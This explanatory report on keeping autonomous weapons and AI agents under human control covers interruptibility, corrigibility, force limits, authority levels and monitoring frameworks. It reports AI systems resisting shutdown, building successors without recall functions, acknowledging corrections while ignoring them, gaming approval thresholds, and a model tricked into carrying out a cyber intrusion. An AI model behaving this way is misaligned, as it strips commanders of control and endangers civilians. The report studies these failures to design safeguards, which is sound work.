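Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not, in the long run, change what it learns to do when nobody is interrupting it. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's behaviour, not as part of the task it is learning. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, another standard rule, uses the action that comes next, even if it is forced, so it needs a small modification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, among those that are not safely interruptible as they stand.

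The proof requires the learner to explore, so a press of the button may take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as learning continues. That would be unacceptable in a live weapon, but developers could accept it in a simulator and fix the program's behaviour before fielding it. A safely interruptible machine also acts as if no further interruption will come, so a drone trained this way might not save fuel for a recall. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to make a machine prepare for a scheduled stop without resisting it.

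Groups of learning machines are even harder to make safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that conditions sufficient for machines that learn about their joint actions are not sufficient for machines that learn independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

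### Corrigibility

Safe interruptibility concerns what a machine learns from being stopped. Corrigibility is broader. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

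Researchers have tried to write a goal that would make an AI system accept being stopped by a single shutdown button. If the machine gets too little credit for shutting down, it has an incentive to prevent the button press, and if it gets too much, it has an incentive to cause one, perhaps by behaving badly. Utility indifference tries to balance the two by giving the machine, when someone presses the button, the credit it would have expected if no one had pressed it.

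The balance gives the machine a perverse incentive to get itself shut down whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. A machine that only watches has an expected payoff of 5. If it arranges for tails to trigger its own shutdown, every case without a shutdown is heads, so the compensation rule credits it with 10 for tails too.

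The other flaw, which matters more for the battery, is that an indifferent machine will not accept even the smallest loss of performance to make sure that the systems it builds obey a stop order. If the planning program wrote new software for the drones and could save a second by leaving out the recall function, its calculation would favour doing so. The commander could then shut down the program, but the drones would carry on.

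*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a design that meets six such requirements, including one about successor systems. The result holds only under three formal conditions, in a favourable environment and with some physical safeguards. A battlefield, where an enemy is trying to disrupt the system, would probably not meet those conditions.

### Do these models describe present AI agents?

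Most of these results concern machines that maximise a single, well-defined quantity. A language-model agent, which uses a text-trained model to plan and carry out tasks, may not work like that. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that self-preservation can conflict with some of them. A shutdown request is also evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop, which may differ from its preferences afterwards. Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's model, in which training does not constrain behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because current systems often apply what they have learned to new cases.

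Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that most leading models complied with shutdown when the instructions were clear, but that some did not do so reliably.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would shut down before causing an existential catastrophe, and the evidence for that claim is indeed thin. But a commander needs an agent to obey far more reliably than that, since one ignored order could lead to an attack on an airport. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so an agent's cooperation is a poor choice as a weapon's only safeguard.

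Training for cooperation can also make a system less effective. Thorstad examines a method by Cullen and colleagues that makes simulated agents neutral between short and long runs, so that they have no reason to prolong a run. The agents then choose between the two at random, even when the longer run would achieve far more.

A separate stop mechanism avoids much of this dispute. MIRI's *New paper* summarises Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch game. Carey favours shutdown guarantees that depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, whereas the game's guarantee depends on the machine's entire set of beliefs and goals being right. For the battery, such a module could cut the planning program's link to the drones whatever the program had calculated, provided the program could not alter the module. Drones already in the air would still need their own stop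 mechanism.

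## How are limits on the kind and amount of force specified?

Limits on force matter most when nobody can stop a weapon in time. They can cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, the rate of fire, the destructive effect of each weapon and the expected harm to civilians. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a set of draft rules from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states restrict target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. The draft is not binding, and a conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

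A commander writes limits on force in words, for people who know the purpose of the operation. Because a drone can only compare sensor readings with stored numbers, someone has to translate each limit into numbers. The drone can follow that translation exactly and still do something the commander never wanted.

### What the weapon may attack

A brigade's order might read "attack air-defence radars", but the drone carries a target profile, a general description of the objects it may strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel as examples of what a profile can contain. For an anti-radar drone, the profile might be a band of radio frequencies and a pattern of pulses. Anything that matches the profile can trigger an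 attack, including an airport radar with similar pulses.

A narrower profile reduces this danger. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, notes that limiting target types can leave fewer unintended objects within the profile, such as civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. But a narrower profile also excludes valid targets. Drones that accept only one model of radar will ignore all the others, and a radar crew might escape by changing the radar's pulse pattern. Even with a perfect profile, a drone can't detect that friendly troops captured the radar an hour ago and are now using it.

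### Where and for how long

The order limits the area with map coordinates, which programmers turn into a geofence, a boundary against which the drone checks its position. The drone should also check the target's position, or it could dive from just inside the boundary at something outside it. This is difficult for a drone that homes on radio signals, because its seeker measures a transmitter's direction better than its distance.

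A geofence also fails if the drone miscalculates its position. Suppose a drone loses satellite navigation and its position estimate drifts by up to one kilometre an hour. After two hours, the fence needs a margin of two kilometres on every side, which shrinks the battery's search area from 600 square kilometres to 416 (26 × 16). Unusual coordinates can also crash the software. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the fault, although the date line's location was well known.

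Duration is the easiest limit to program, since the drone needs only a clock. The order sets a start and end time, and a timer disarms the drone or sends it home. But the situation can change before the timer runs out, for example if friendly troops arrive early. The ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful throughout the area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. If both the area and the period are halved, the battery commander has roughly a quarter as much to foresee.

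### How many attacks, and how fast

An order that allows "no more than four attacks" is programmed as a counter that blocks the weapon when it reaches four. The programmer has to decide what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as one attack, even if it strikes several times at once. By that definition, two missiles fired together at one radar are one attack, but a counter wired to the launch rail would record two. The weapon also has to store the count in permanent memory, or restarting its computer would reset it to zero. Even if the counter works correctly, an enemy can set out four decoys to use up the allowed attacks.

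The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter bomblets, contains a physical version of this limit. The ICRC explains that the ban does not cover a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target object and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The limit applies to each munition, so an army could still release 180 submunitions by firing twenty munitions with nine in each.

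A limit on the rate of fire gives people time to notice a mistake before the next attack. A commander can order a wait for a damage report after each strike, or software can enforce a minimum interval between launches. A single drone needs only a clock to keep to the interval, but drones sharing a limit also need to know when the others fired. Rate limits work poorly for defence against several missiles at once. If a ship's gun may engage only once every ten seconds and four missiles arrive within twenty seconds, it can fire at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, so at least one missile gets through even if the gun never misses.

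### How much destruction

The simplest way to limit explosive effect is to load a smaller warhead. When a drone carries several weapons, the order might forbid using the larger ones within 500 metres of a building. The software then needs an up-to-date map of buildings, and a new hospital tent won't be on it. Limiting the size of the warhead also doesn't limit the damage if the target is a fuel store.

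Expected civilian harm is the hardest limit to specify, because the drone can't measure it. Software could estimate it by multiplying the area a warhead endangers by the local population density. For one hectare and 300 people per square kilometre, the estimate is three people (0.01 × 300). But that hectare could be an empty field or a full school. The ICRC says the law also counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, however distant or delayed, which might include a hospital losing power.

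A threshold for each attack can permit a great deal of harm in total. If an order allows any attack with an expected civilian toll below one, fifty attacks at 0.9 each would comply, with a total expected toll of 45.

A fixed numerical threshold also does not match the legal test, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That advantage changes during the operation. The ICRC accepts that an attacker who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger air attack may judge each strike in light of the attack as a whole. By the same reasoning, once the drones have silenced enough radars for the aircraft to pass, destroying another brings less military advantage. Civilian harm that was acceptable an hour earlier may then be excessive, but a drone with a fixed threshold would still attack.

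The ICRC would avoid most of these estimates by allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This limit is easier to state in an order, and it is much easier to meet at sea than near a town.

### Magazines, geofences and orders

Each limit can be physical, set in software, or both, and part of what the commander wants usually appears only in the orders.

| Limit | Physical form | Software form | An order that software may not capture |
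|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | A seeker that detects only radio signals | Target profile | Spare any radar our troops have captured |
| Area | Fuel, which limits range | Geofence | Keep away from refugees on the road |
| Duration | Fuel or battery life | Timer | Stop when the aircraft are through |
| Number of engagements | Missiles on board | Counter | Use no more force than the task needs |
| Rate of fire | Reloading time | Minimum interval | Wait until someone has assessed the damage |
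| Destructive effect | Size of the warhead | Choice of weapon | Leave the bridge usable |
| Civilian harm | None | Estimate from population data | Refuse any attack with excessive civilian harm |

Physical limits survive hacking, jamming and most bugs. A drone with one warhead can't make a second attack, whatever its software does. But physical limits are crude, and nobody can adjust them in flight. At 150 kilometres per hour, a drone with two hours of fuel could fly 300 kilometres, far beyond the 30-by-20-kilometre search area.

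Software limits can follow the edge of an airport, and the battery can change them by radio, but they can also contain programming errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code across the industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some rigorously tested programs. At the rate for rigorously tested programs, a 500-line program that checks a counter would contain at most 0.25 errors on average, while the 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain between 2,000 and 10,000. A force limit, like the shutoff Medin proposed, should therefore have its own small program.

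Another risk is that the system loosens its own limits. The GGE on LAWS wants mission parameters that the system cannot "significantly" modify without human intervention. If the battery's planning program reassigns search strips within the area the brigade approved, the change seems harmless. Extending the area northwards would plainly be significant. Sending all fifty drones into the strip beside the airport is harder to classify, because it leaves the outer boundary unchanged but greatly increases the danger at one point.

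An order that is not built into a weapon's hardware or software constrains only people. A battery commander can obey it by not launching a drone, but it has no effect on a drone already out of contact.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

In a 2016 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Scharre argues that a weapon's risk depends on both its probability of failure and its damage potential, which is the damage it could do before a person takes corrective action. An autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because nobody has to approve the next shot after a mistake.

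Scharre illustrates this with anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and make the same error. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If it goes astray, it can hit only something within its narrow field of view, and the crew can stop launching more missiles. The Harpy can search for over two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, though it can strike only one. Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. If a person approves each target, the person can stop the drone after one bad shot. If no one has to approve targets, the drone could keep attacking wrong ones until it ran out of missiles.

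According to Scharre, damage potential depends on the inherent hazard of the weapon and its targets, the time until corrective action, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the geographical reach. He gives no equation, but most of these factors fit into a simple bound:

harm ≤ min(N, r × t) × h

Here N is the cap on engagements, r is the number of engagements per minute and t is the intervention time, meaning the time from the start of a fault to the moment a human command stops its effects. The harm from one wrong engagement, at its worst, is h. Whichever is smaller, the cap or the number of attacks that fit into the intervention time, limits the number of wrong engagements. (Reach has no symbol of its own. It affects how many wrong targets the weapon can find and how bad h could be.)

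Suppose the battery replaces its single-use drones with reusable ones that carry twenty small missiles each, and a fault makes one drone treat every vehicle as a target. If the drone attacks six times a minute and the battery needs three minutes to stop it, it could make 18 wrong attacks (6 × 3). A cap of four attacks would prevent 14 of them.

| Situation | Calculation | Possible wrong engagements |
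|---|---|---|
| Three minutes to intervene | min(20, 6 × 3) | 18 |
| The same, with a cap of 4 | min(4, 6 × 3) | 4 |
| The same, with one attack a minute and no cap | min(20, 1 × 3) | 3 |
| 30 seconds to intervene, no cap | min(20, 6 × 0.5) | 3 |
| No contact for two hours, no cap | min(20, 6 × 120) | 20 |
| No contact for two hours, cap of 4 | min(4, 6 × 120) | 4 |

A slower rate of fire or a faster reaction works slightly better than the cap while the battery can reach the drone. Neither helps once contact is lost, because even at one attack a minute the drone could fire all twenty missiles within twenty minutes. The cap applies with or without contact, but it also stops a drone that has made four correct attacks. A time limit helps by limiting t, since a fault can't continue after the weapon has shut down.

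The bound assumes that the counter works and that someone has estimated h honestly. It also helps little when a single mistake could be catastrophic. In a crisis, one missile fired at a rival's warship might start a war, and even a cap of one missile would permit that. Limits on target type and area reduce h, so they deal with that danger better. A malfunctioning weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog. Troops have to keep clear of a drone that ignores commands, as they would of a minefield.

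### One cap for fifty drones

Because identical weapons share their software flaws, Scharre wants armed forces to add up the potential damage from all autonomous weapons of the same type operating at one time. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that autonomous weapons could attack their own side much faster than people could, and describes this risk as an incentive for armed forces to keep a human fail-safe.

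If fifty of the reusable drones share a fault and each has its own cap of four engagements, they can still make 200 wrong engagements in total. That is far fewer than the 900 possible without caps (50 × 18), but a brigade commander who wants no more than twelve attacks in total therefore needs a single count for the whole fleet.

The simplest shared counter sits at the battery's command post. Before attacking, a drone sends the post a request. If any attacks remain, the post subtracts one from the total and sends back permission for one attack. The post has to check and subtract in a single step, or two drones could receive the last permission and the fleet would make thirteen attacks. It also has to treat every permission as used until the drone returns it, because a drone that has gone silent may already have attacked.

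Jamming cuts the drones off from the counter. If they need a new permission for each attack, jamming stops the whole operation. If they fall back on their individual caps, the fleet's limit rises from twelve to 200 when nobody can recall them, so an enemy could remove the fleet-wide limit by jamming. Falling back is the worse choice if the drones might share a fault.

Handing out the permissions before launch preserves the cap even if radio contact is lost. Twelve drones take off with one permission each, and the other 38 can only search. But the twelve may find nothing while the others find radars they can't attack. As a compromise, the battery could load six permissions before launch and keep six at the command post. The fleet could then make up to six attacks under complete jamming and up to twelve with good communications.

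If permissions expired, the battery could reuse those that a silent drone never needed. For example, a permission might last 20 minutes, and the command post might wait 21 before giving it to another drone. The extra minute protects against small clock errors. If the silent drone's clock is more than a minute behind, both drones may attack under the same permission.

Decoys are a problem for shared caps as well, since twelve cheap transmitters could use up the allowance. The brigade can grant more, and an allowance that runs out early gives someone a reason to check what the drones have been hitting. A cap on one battery also doesn't limit the rest of the army. Ten batteries with the same faulty software and twelve permissions each could make 120 wrong attacks. A higher headquarters would have to manage a cap for all ten, over longer radio links that are probably easier to cut.

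### Should a machine select people as targets?

The sharpest dispute over limits on force is about which types of target to allow. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples include a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

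Its argument is based on the time between activation and attack. The person who activates the weapon has to judge the target's status in advance, and that status must not change before the strike. A tank will almost certainly still be a military object in two hours, but a lorry that carried soldiers this morning may carry fleeing families this afternoon and look the same to a sensor.

Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds. Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. The ICRC observes that armies have no single agreed way to surrender, and that some states read a white flag as surrender while others read it only as a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle could look much like one about to raise it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which can depend on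 intent. For example, a civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that no one will be left alive.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning systems that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew. The law already draws a similar distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The working paper responded to a July 2026 draft that contained no ban on targeting people and had dropped an earlier restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by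 nature. The expert group adopted its final report that September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Opponents think such rules would prevent lawful attacks. A lorry is a legitimate target while it is full of ammunition, as is a bridge while a column is advancing across it, but a drone out of contact would have to ignore both. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Another concern is that rivals will not restrain themselves. Slides by Scharre (2018) quote Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, as warning in 2016 that others "are not going to be as constrained as we are". They also quote General Paul Selva, then the second-highest US officer, who in 2017 favoured keeping humans in lethal decisions. Both were speaking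 about autonomy in general, before the ICRC began calling for binding rules in 2021.

Troops who need protection are a harder case. Suppose infantry attack an outpost at night, and jamming has cut off its automatic guns from their remote operators. Under the ICRC's rule, the guns may not select the attackers as targets on their own. But soldiers inside the outpost could fire the guns by cable, and people on foot move slowly enough for a human to respond. The rule still allows automatic defences against missiles, where machine speed is needed most. The objection to the rule is strongest for an unmanned post, where a delay could lose equipment and perhaps the position, but no lives at the post.

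Small drones expose a weakness in the rule for objects. A shop-bought quadcopter becomes a weapon when someone attaches a grenade, but an automatic gun protecting troops may be unable to distinguish it from one carrying a journalist's camera. The rule would stop the gun from engaging converted drones automatically if they count as military only by use. It would allow the gun to engage them if they count as enemy weapons, and so as military by nature, but the gun may still be unable to identify them. Armed forces will not readily accept a rule that leaves them exposed to a common threat, so a treaty would have to state explicitly how converted drones are classified.

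The ICRC has the better argument on banning autonomous weapons that target people, because its opponents have not explained how a target profile could recognise surrender. It is less certain that such a ban would hold in a war, because states have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, its closest precedent.

### Force without a warhead

The formula works only if someone can count the engagements and estimate the worst case, and in cyber operations often neither is possible. Suppose a cyber unit tries to disable the same air-defence radars by corrupting the software that controls them. A single command that disables thirty radars could count as one engagement or thirty. If the code copies itself, r can grow with every machine it reaches, and stopping the sender does not stop the copies. The harm from each infection could range from a ten-minute restart to weeks of repairs. The airport's radar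 could also fail if it runs the same software, even though it lies outside every boundary on the map.

The unit could still limit the code by giving it a list of permitted machines, forbidding it to copy itself, setting an expiry date and choosing changes that the enemy can reverse after the war. Software can check these restrictions on access and spread, but they don't specify an amount of force, because the damage depends on what else relies on the machines.

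Systems that only recommend targets present a different difficulty because they use no force themselves. The ICRC lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* and leaves them out of its position paper. By contrast, CNA (2018), an American research organisation, urged governments discussing autonomous weapons to consider technologies that contribute to targeting without making the final decision to attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system whose AI advises on lethal force and poses risks specific to modern AI, whether or not a human stands between the AI and the use of force.

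The harm a planning program causes depends on the people who review its recommendations. If it recommends 60 targets an hour and 5 per cent are wrong, reviewers have three errors to catch each hour. One wrong attack goes ahead if they catch two, and all three go ahead if they approve everything. The brigade could cap approvals at ten an hour, which would limit the number of attacks and give staff six minutes for each. But if the program ranked its mistakes near the top of the list, all three could still be among the ten approved.

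## How is authority to use force divided into levels?

No commander can approve every shot, so armed forces divide the authority to fire into levels. The practice is much older than AI. Under US Pacific Fleet gunnery doctrine from the age of torpedo bombers, a ship's captain was responsible for opening fire, but captains were instructed to delegate that authority to subordinates when time mattered most. A captain who did so no longer decided whether to fire at a particular aircraft, but could still set the conditions for firing and take the authority back.

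### Hold, tight and free

The Army Study Guide, a website with US Army training material, defines the three weapons control statuses under which air-defence units operate. Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly.

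Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Suppose a radar shows twenty aircraft, of which the crew has identified twelve as friendly and three as hostile. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at the three hostile aircraft, while weapons free also allows it to fire at the five unknowns. Weapons free therefore risks shooting down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and weapons tight risks letting an unidentified bomber through.

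A commander delegates authority to fire by announcing a looser status and withdraws it by announcing a stricter one. The order is only a couple of words long, which helps on a poor radio link. The status is separate from the air-defence warning, which is red when an attack is imminent or in progress, yellow when one is probable and white when one is improbable. A commander might keep weapons tight during a red warning because friendly aircraft are returning. An automatic system that loosened its own status whenever the warning level rose would take that choice away from the commander.

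The statuses also depend on the crew's common sense. Soldiers usually know when someone is attacking them, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as self-defence for an unmanned gun and whether saving a machine justifies firing. For the fifty drones, "hold" could mean no attacks.

### More expected deaths, a more senior approver

Planners of air strikes often estimate how many civilians an attack would kill and compare the estimate with a cut-off. An officer running the operation can approve a strike below the cut-off, but a request for one above it goes to a general or a minister. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. A government can take authority back by lowering the cut-off, without rewriting the rest of its rules of engagement.

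The cut-off determines only who can approve a strike. A strike that would probably kill two civilians is still unlawful if that harm is excessive for the military advantage. The cut-off also gives planners in a hurry a reason to report 29 expected deaths when their real estimate is 31, or to split one attack into two, each with 20 expected deaths, so that neither needs the minister's approval. A planning program trained to get strikes approved quickly could learn to do both, so the estimate should come from a different source.

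### Aegis, from manual to automatic

Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends many US warships. It can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its crews can choose how much to delegate to the computer. In manual mode, operators choose the target and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to engage the target, and a person decides whether to do so. A further mode automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before launch. In the fully automatic mode, "auto-special", Aegis fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless somebody stops it.

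The crew loads those conditions as "doctrine statements", each of which defines an automatic action for one type of target. One statement might make the system engage anything that flies below 100 metres at more than twice the speed of sound, approaches from the west and gives no friendly identification signal. An airliner would not meet those conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for warship manuals, describes crews inserting doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The captain therefore delegates a narrow class of engagements, considered in advance, and not the whole defence of the ship.

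The captain can withdraw the delegation by deactivating a statement or choosing a more manual mode. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a physical control, a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. Having the hardware ready to fire is separate from having permission to fire. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a navy training slide, describes a state in which the crew has fitted the firing devices and the commander may allow automatic engagement, but someone must still act before any weapon can fire.

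Montgomery, a US Navy commander, wrote a fictional scenario about the risks of caution. A destroyer passes a disputed reef in the South China Sea with Aegis set to require an operator's permission, which Montgomery calls standard procedure in peacetime. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. The scenario illustrates why a captain might want one narrow automatic statement active even on a peacetime patrol.

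Aegis is a weaker precedent for drones that hunt on their own. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Aegis with Harpy-class munitions because each can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Scharre objects to that kind of comparison in the US Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, because people on the ship supervise Aegis and can turn it off. He thinks the fair comparison would be a ship set to full auto-special and pointed at enemy territory with nobody left on board. The battery is in roughly that position once jamming cuts off its drones, so it has to rely more on the conditions it sets before launch.

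### Building a scheme for AI

A scheme of authority levels begins with a list of everything the system can do, including actions that involve no weapon. Commanders then score each action on how hard it would be to reverse, how much harm they expect from it, and how likely it is to provoke a wider conflict. The highest score should determine the action's rank, because an average can hide a serious danger. For example, pointing a targeting radar at a foreign warship hurts nobody and can be stopped immediately, so on a scale from 0 to 4 it might score 0 for irreversibility, 0 for harm and 4 for escalation. The average is only 1.3, but a junior operator should not be able to do it alone.

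The scheme should then name the post that approves requests at each level, because "a human" could mean whoever is nearest the screen. It should also name a deputy, so that requests don't pile up when the brigade commander is asleep, and state what the system does while it waits for a decision.

A system's authority to use force should narrow under some conditions, such as doubtful position data, a lost link or a report of civilians. This can happen automatically, since a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than a missed target. Widening that authority should require approval from a person entitled to grant it. The main exception is missile defence, where a commander can approve a narrow automatic response in advance, as Aegis crews do. *Meaningful human command* (2023) extends this idea to "advance control directives", which people draw up before deployment so that someone remains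 responsible when events move too fast for live control.

Finally, every permission should expire. For the fifty drones, a scheme might look like this:

| Level | Action | Approver | What tightens it | Permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search, track, fly home | None | A recall order | The whole flight |
| 2 | Move drones between search strips | None, within limits the battery sets | More than ten drones in one strip | 30 minutes |
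| 3 | Attack a radar in open country | Battery commander, by standing permission | Doubtful position data, or friendly troops nearby | 20 minutes |
| 4 | Attack within two kilometres of buildings | Brigade commander, for each target | A report of civilians at the target | 3 minutes or one attack |
| 5 | Attack anything outside the search area | Division commander, for each target | Any change in the target's position | 3 minutes or one attack |

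Suppose friendly troops reach the northern edge an hour early. The battery commander withdraws the standing permission at level 3, and every drone in contact must request approval before attacking. A drone behind a hill doesn't receive the order, but its permission runs out within 20 minutes anyway. An expiry time therefore limits how long a drone that has lost contact can keep acting on a withdrawn permission.

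Shorter permissions are safer, but jamming is more likely to make them lapse. If a drone tries to renew once a minute and each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, it will fail to renew a five-minute permission about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For a 20-minute permission, the figure is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). Real jamming tends to last for long stretches, so failed attempts cluster and the 20-minute permission would lapse more than 1 per cent of the time.

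The battery can't add such a scheme on the eve of an operation if the drones have no way to enforce it. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an armed force fields a system, and wants certification before the government awards a contract. (US policy also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, but that concerns whether to develop and field them, not who may approve a particular attack.)

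### Measuring control during a mission

The table treats a drone as either in contact or not, and either within its permissions or outside them. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, argues that control over an AI agent is a matter of degree and can decline during a mission. An agent that interprets orders in ordinary language may misread them, or acknowledge a correction and then plan around it. Sahoo's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework measures the decline with a Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures that each run from 0 to 1:

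CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

| Measure | How to calculate it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| n₁, interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| n₂, correction | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change, then divided by a target ratio, with a ceiling of 1 | 0.6 |
| n₃, beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
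| n₄, irreversibility | Share of the irreversibility budget that remains | 0.3 |
| n₅, freshness | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed status check, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
| n₆, coherence | Share of agents in the group that answer test commands correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The irreversibility budget deals with actions that are minor individually but add up. Each use of a tool gets a score from 0, for actions such as reading a database, to 1, for actions such as transmitting a weapons release authorisation. The agent keeps a running total and must stop and ask for new authority when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. A group of agents also shares a collective budget.

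The score determines how much an agent may do. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions and its budget is frozen. From 0.2 to 0.4, it may hold position and protect itself but needs explicit authorisation for anything else. Below 0.2, it enters a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent's arguments can't change them.

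Sahoo works through an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5, the group has 25, and operators confirm the drones' status every 15 minutes. The score starts at 0.92. In minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that a valuable target is nearby. The belief measure drops to 0.64, and the score drops with it. In minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. Five minutes later, the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has the false source flagged for the whole group. The score recovers to 0.71, and then to 0.86 by minute 45.

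Contrary to Sahoo's claim, taking the lowest measure doesn't capture the combined effect of false beliefs and ignored corrections. The belief measure alone sets the score of 0.58, which would have been the same if every drone had obeyed. The correction measure is 0.67, because Sahoo divides the drone's 40 per cent compliance by a target of 0.6. That is above the alert threshold, so a drone can disregard most of an order without triggering that alert. The figures imply a target of 1 at the start of the mission, which would have made the measure 0.4, on the edge of the next restriction.

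The remaining share of the budget is one of the six measures, so a drone that has spent more than 40 per cent of its budget scores below 0.6 and loses permission for irreversible actions. With a budget of 5, this happens once it has spent more than 2, and it cannot use most of the rest unless the commander tops it up.

These faults look fixable, for example by giving the budget its own rule and leaving it out of the score. Measuring interpretation is harder because it requires expressing the distance between two meanings as a number. The framework is a design that nobody has tried in the field. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration and that commanders may struggle to keep up with the extra monitoring. An enemy could also feed in odd data to lower the score and restrict the drones. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and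 varying them at random.

### A gate between the model and the weapon

Burak Oktenli's 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, proposes a simpler approach. This approach treats the AI as a black box and governs only its authority to act, so nobody has to measure what the system believes.

Oktenli starts from a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers tricked a model into treating the attack as an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Because a safeguard inside the model can be fooled along with it, Oktenli wants a separate layer at the point of action to decide whether each action is authorised, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control.

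The layer can let the drone act, hand the decision to a human, hold the action, or abort it. It lets a drone move to another strip, or attack a radar in open country if the drone has a valid permission and the commander has delegated that class of attack. If the radar is near a school, the layer hands the decision to the brigade commander and holds the attack for a limited time. If the commander doesn't answer in that time, the layer aborts the attack. It also hands the decision to a human if the drone's inputs look unreliable, or if the proposed action doesn't match the drone's own assessment, such as when the drone proposes to attack something it has classified as probably civilian.

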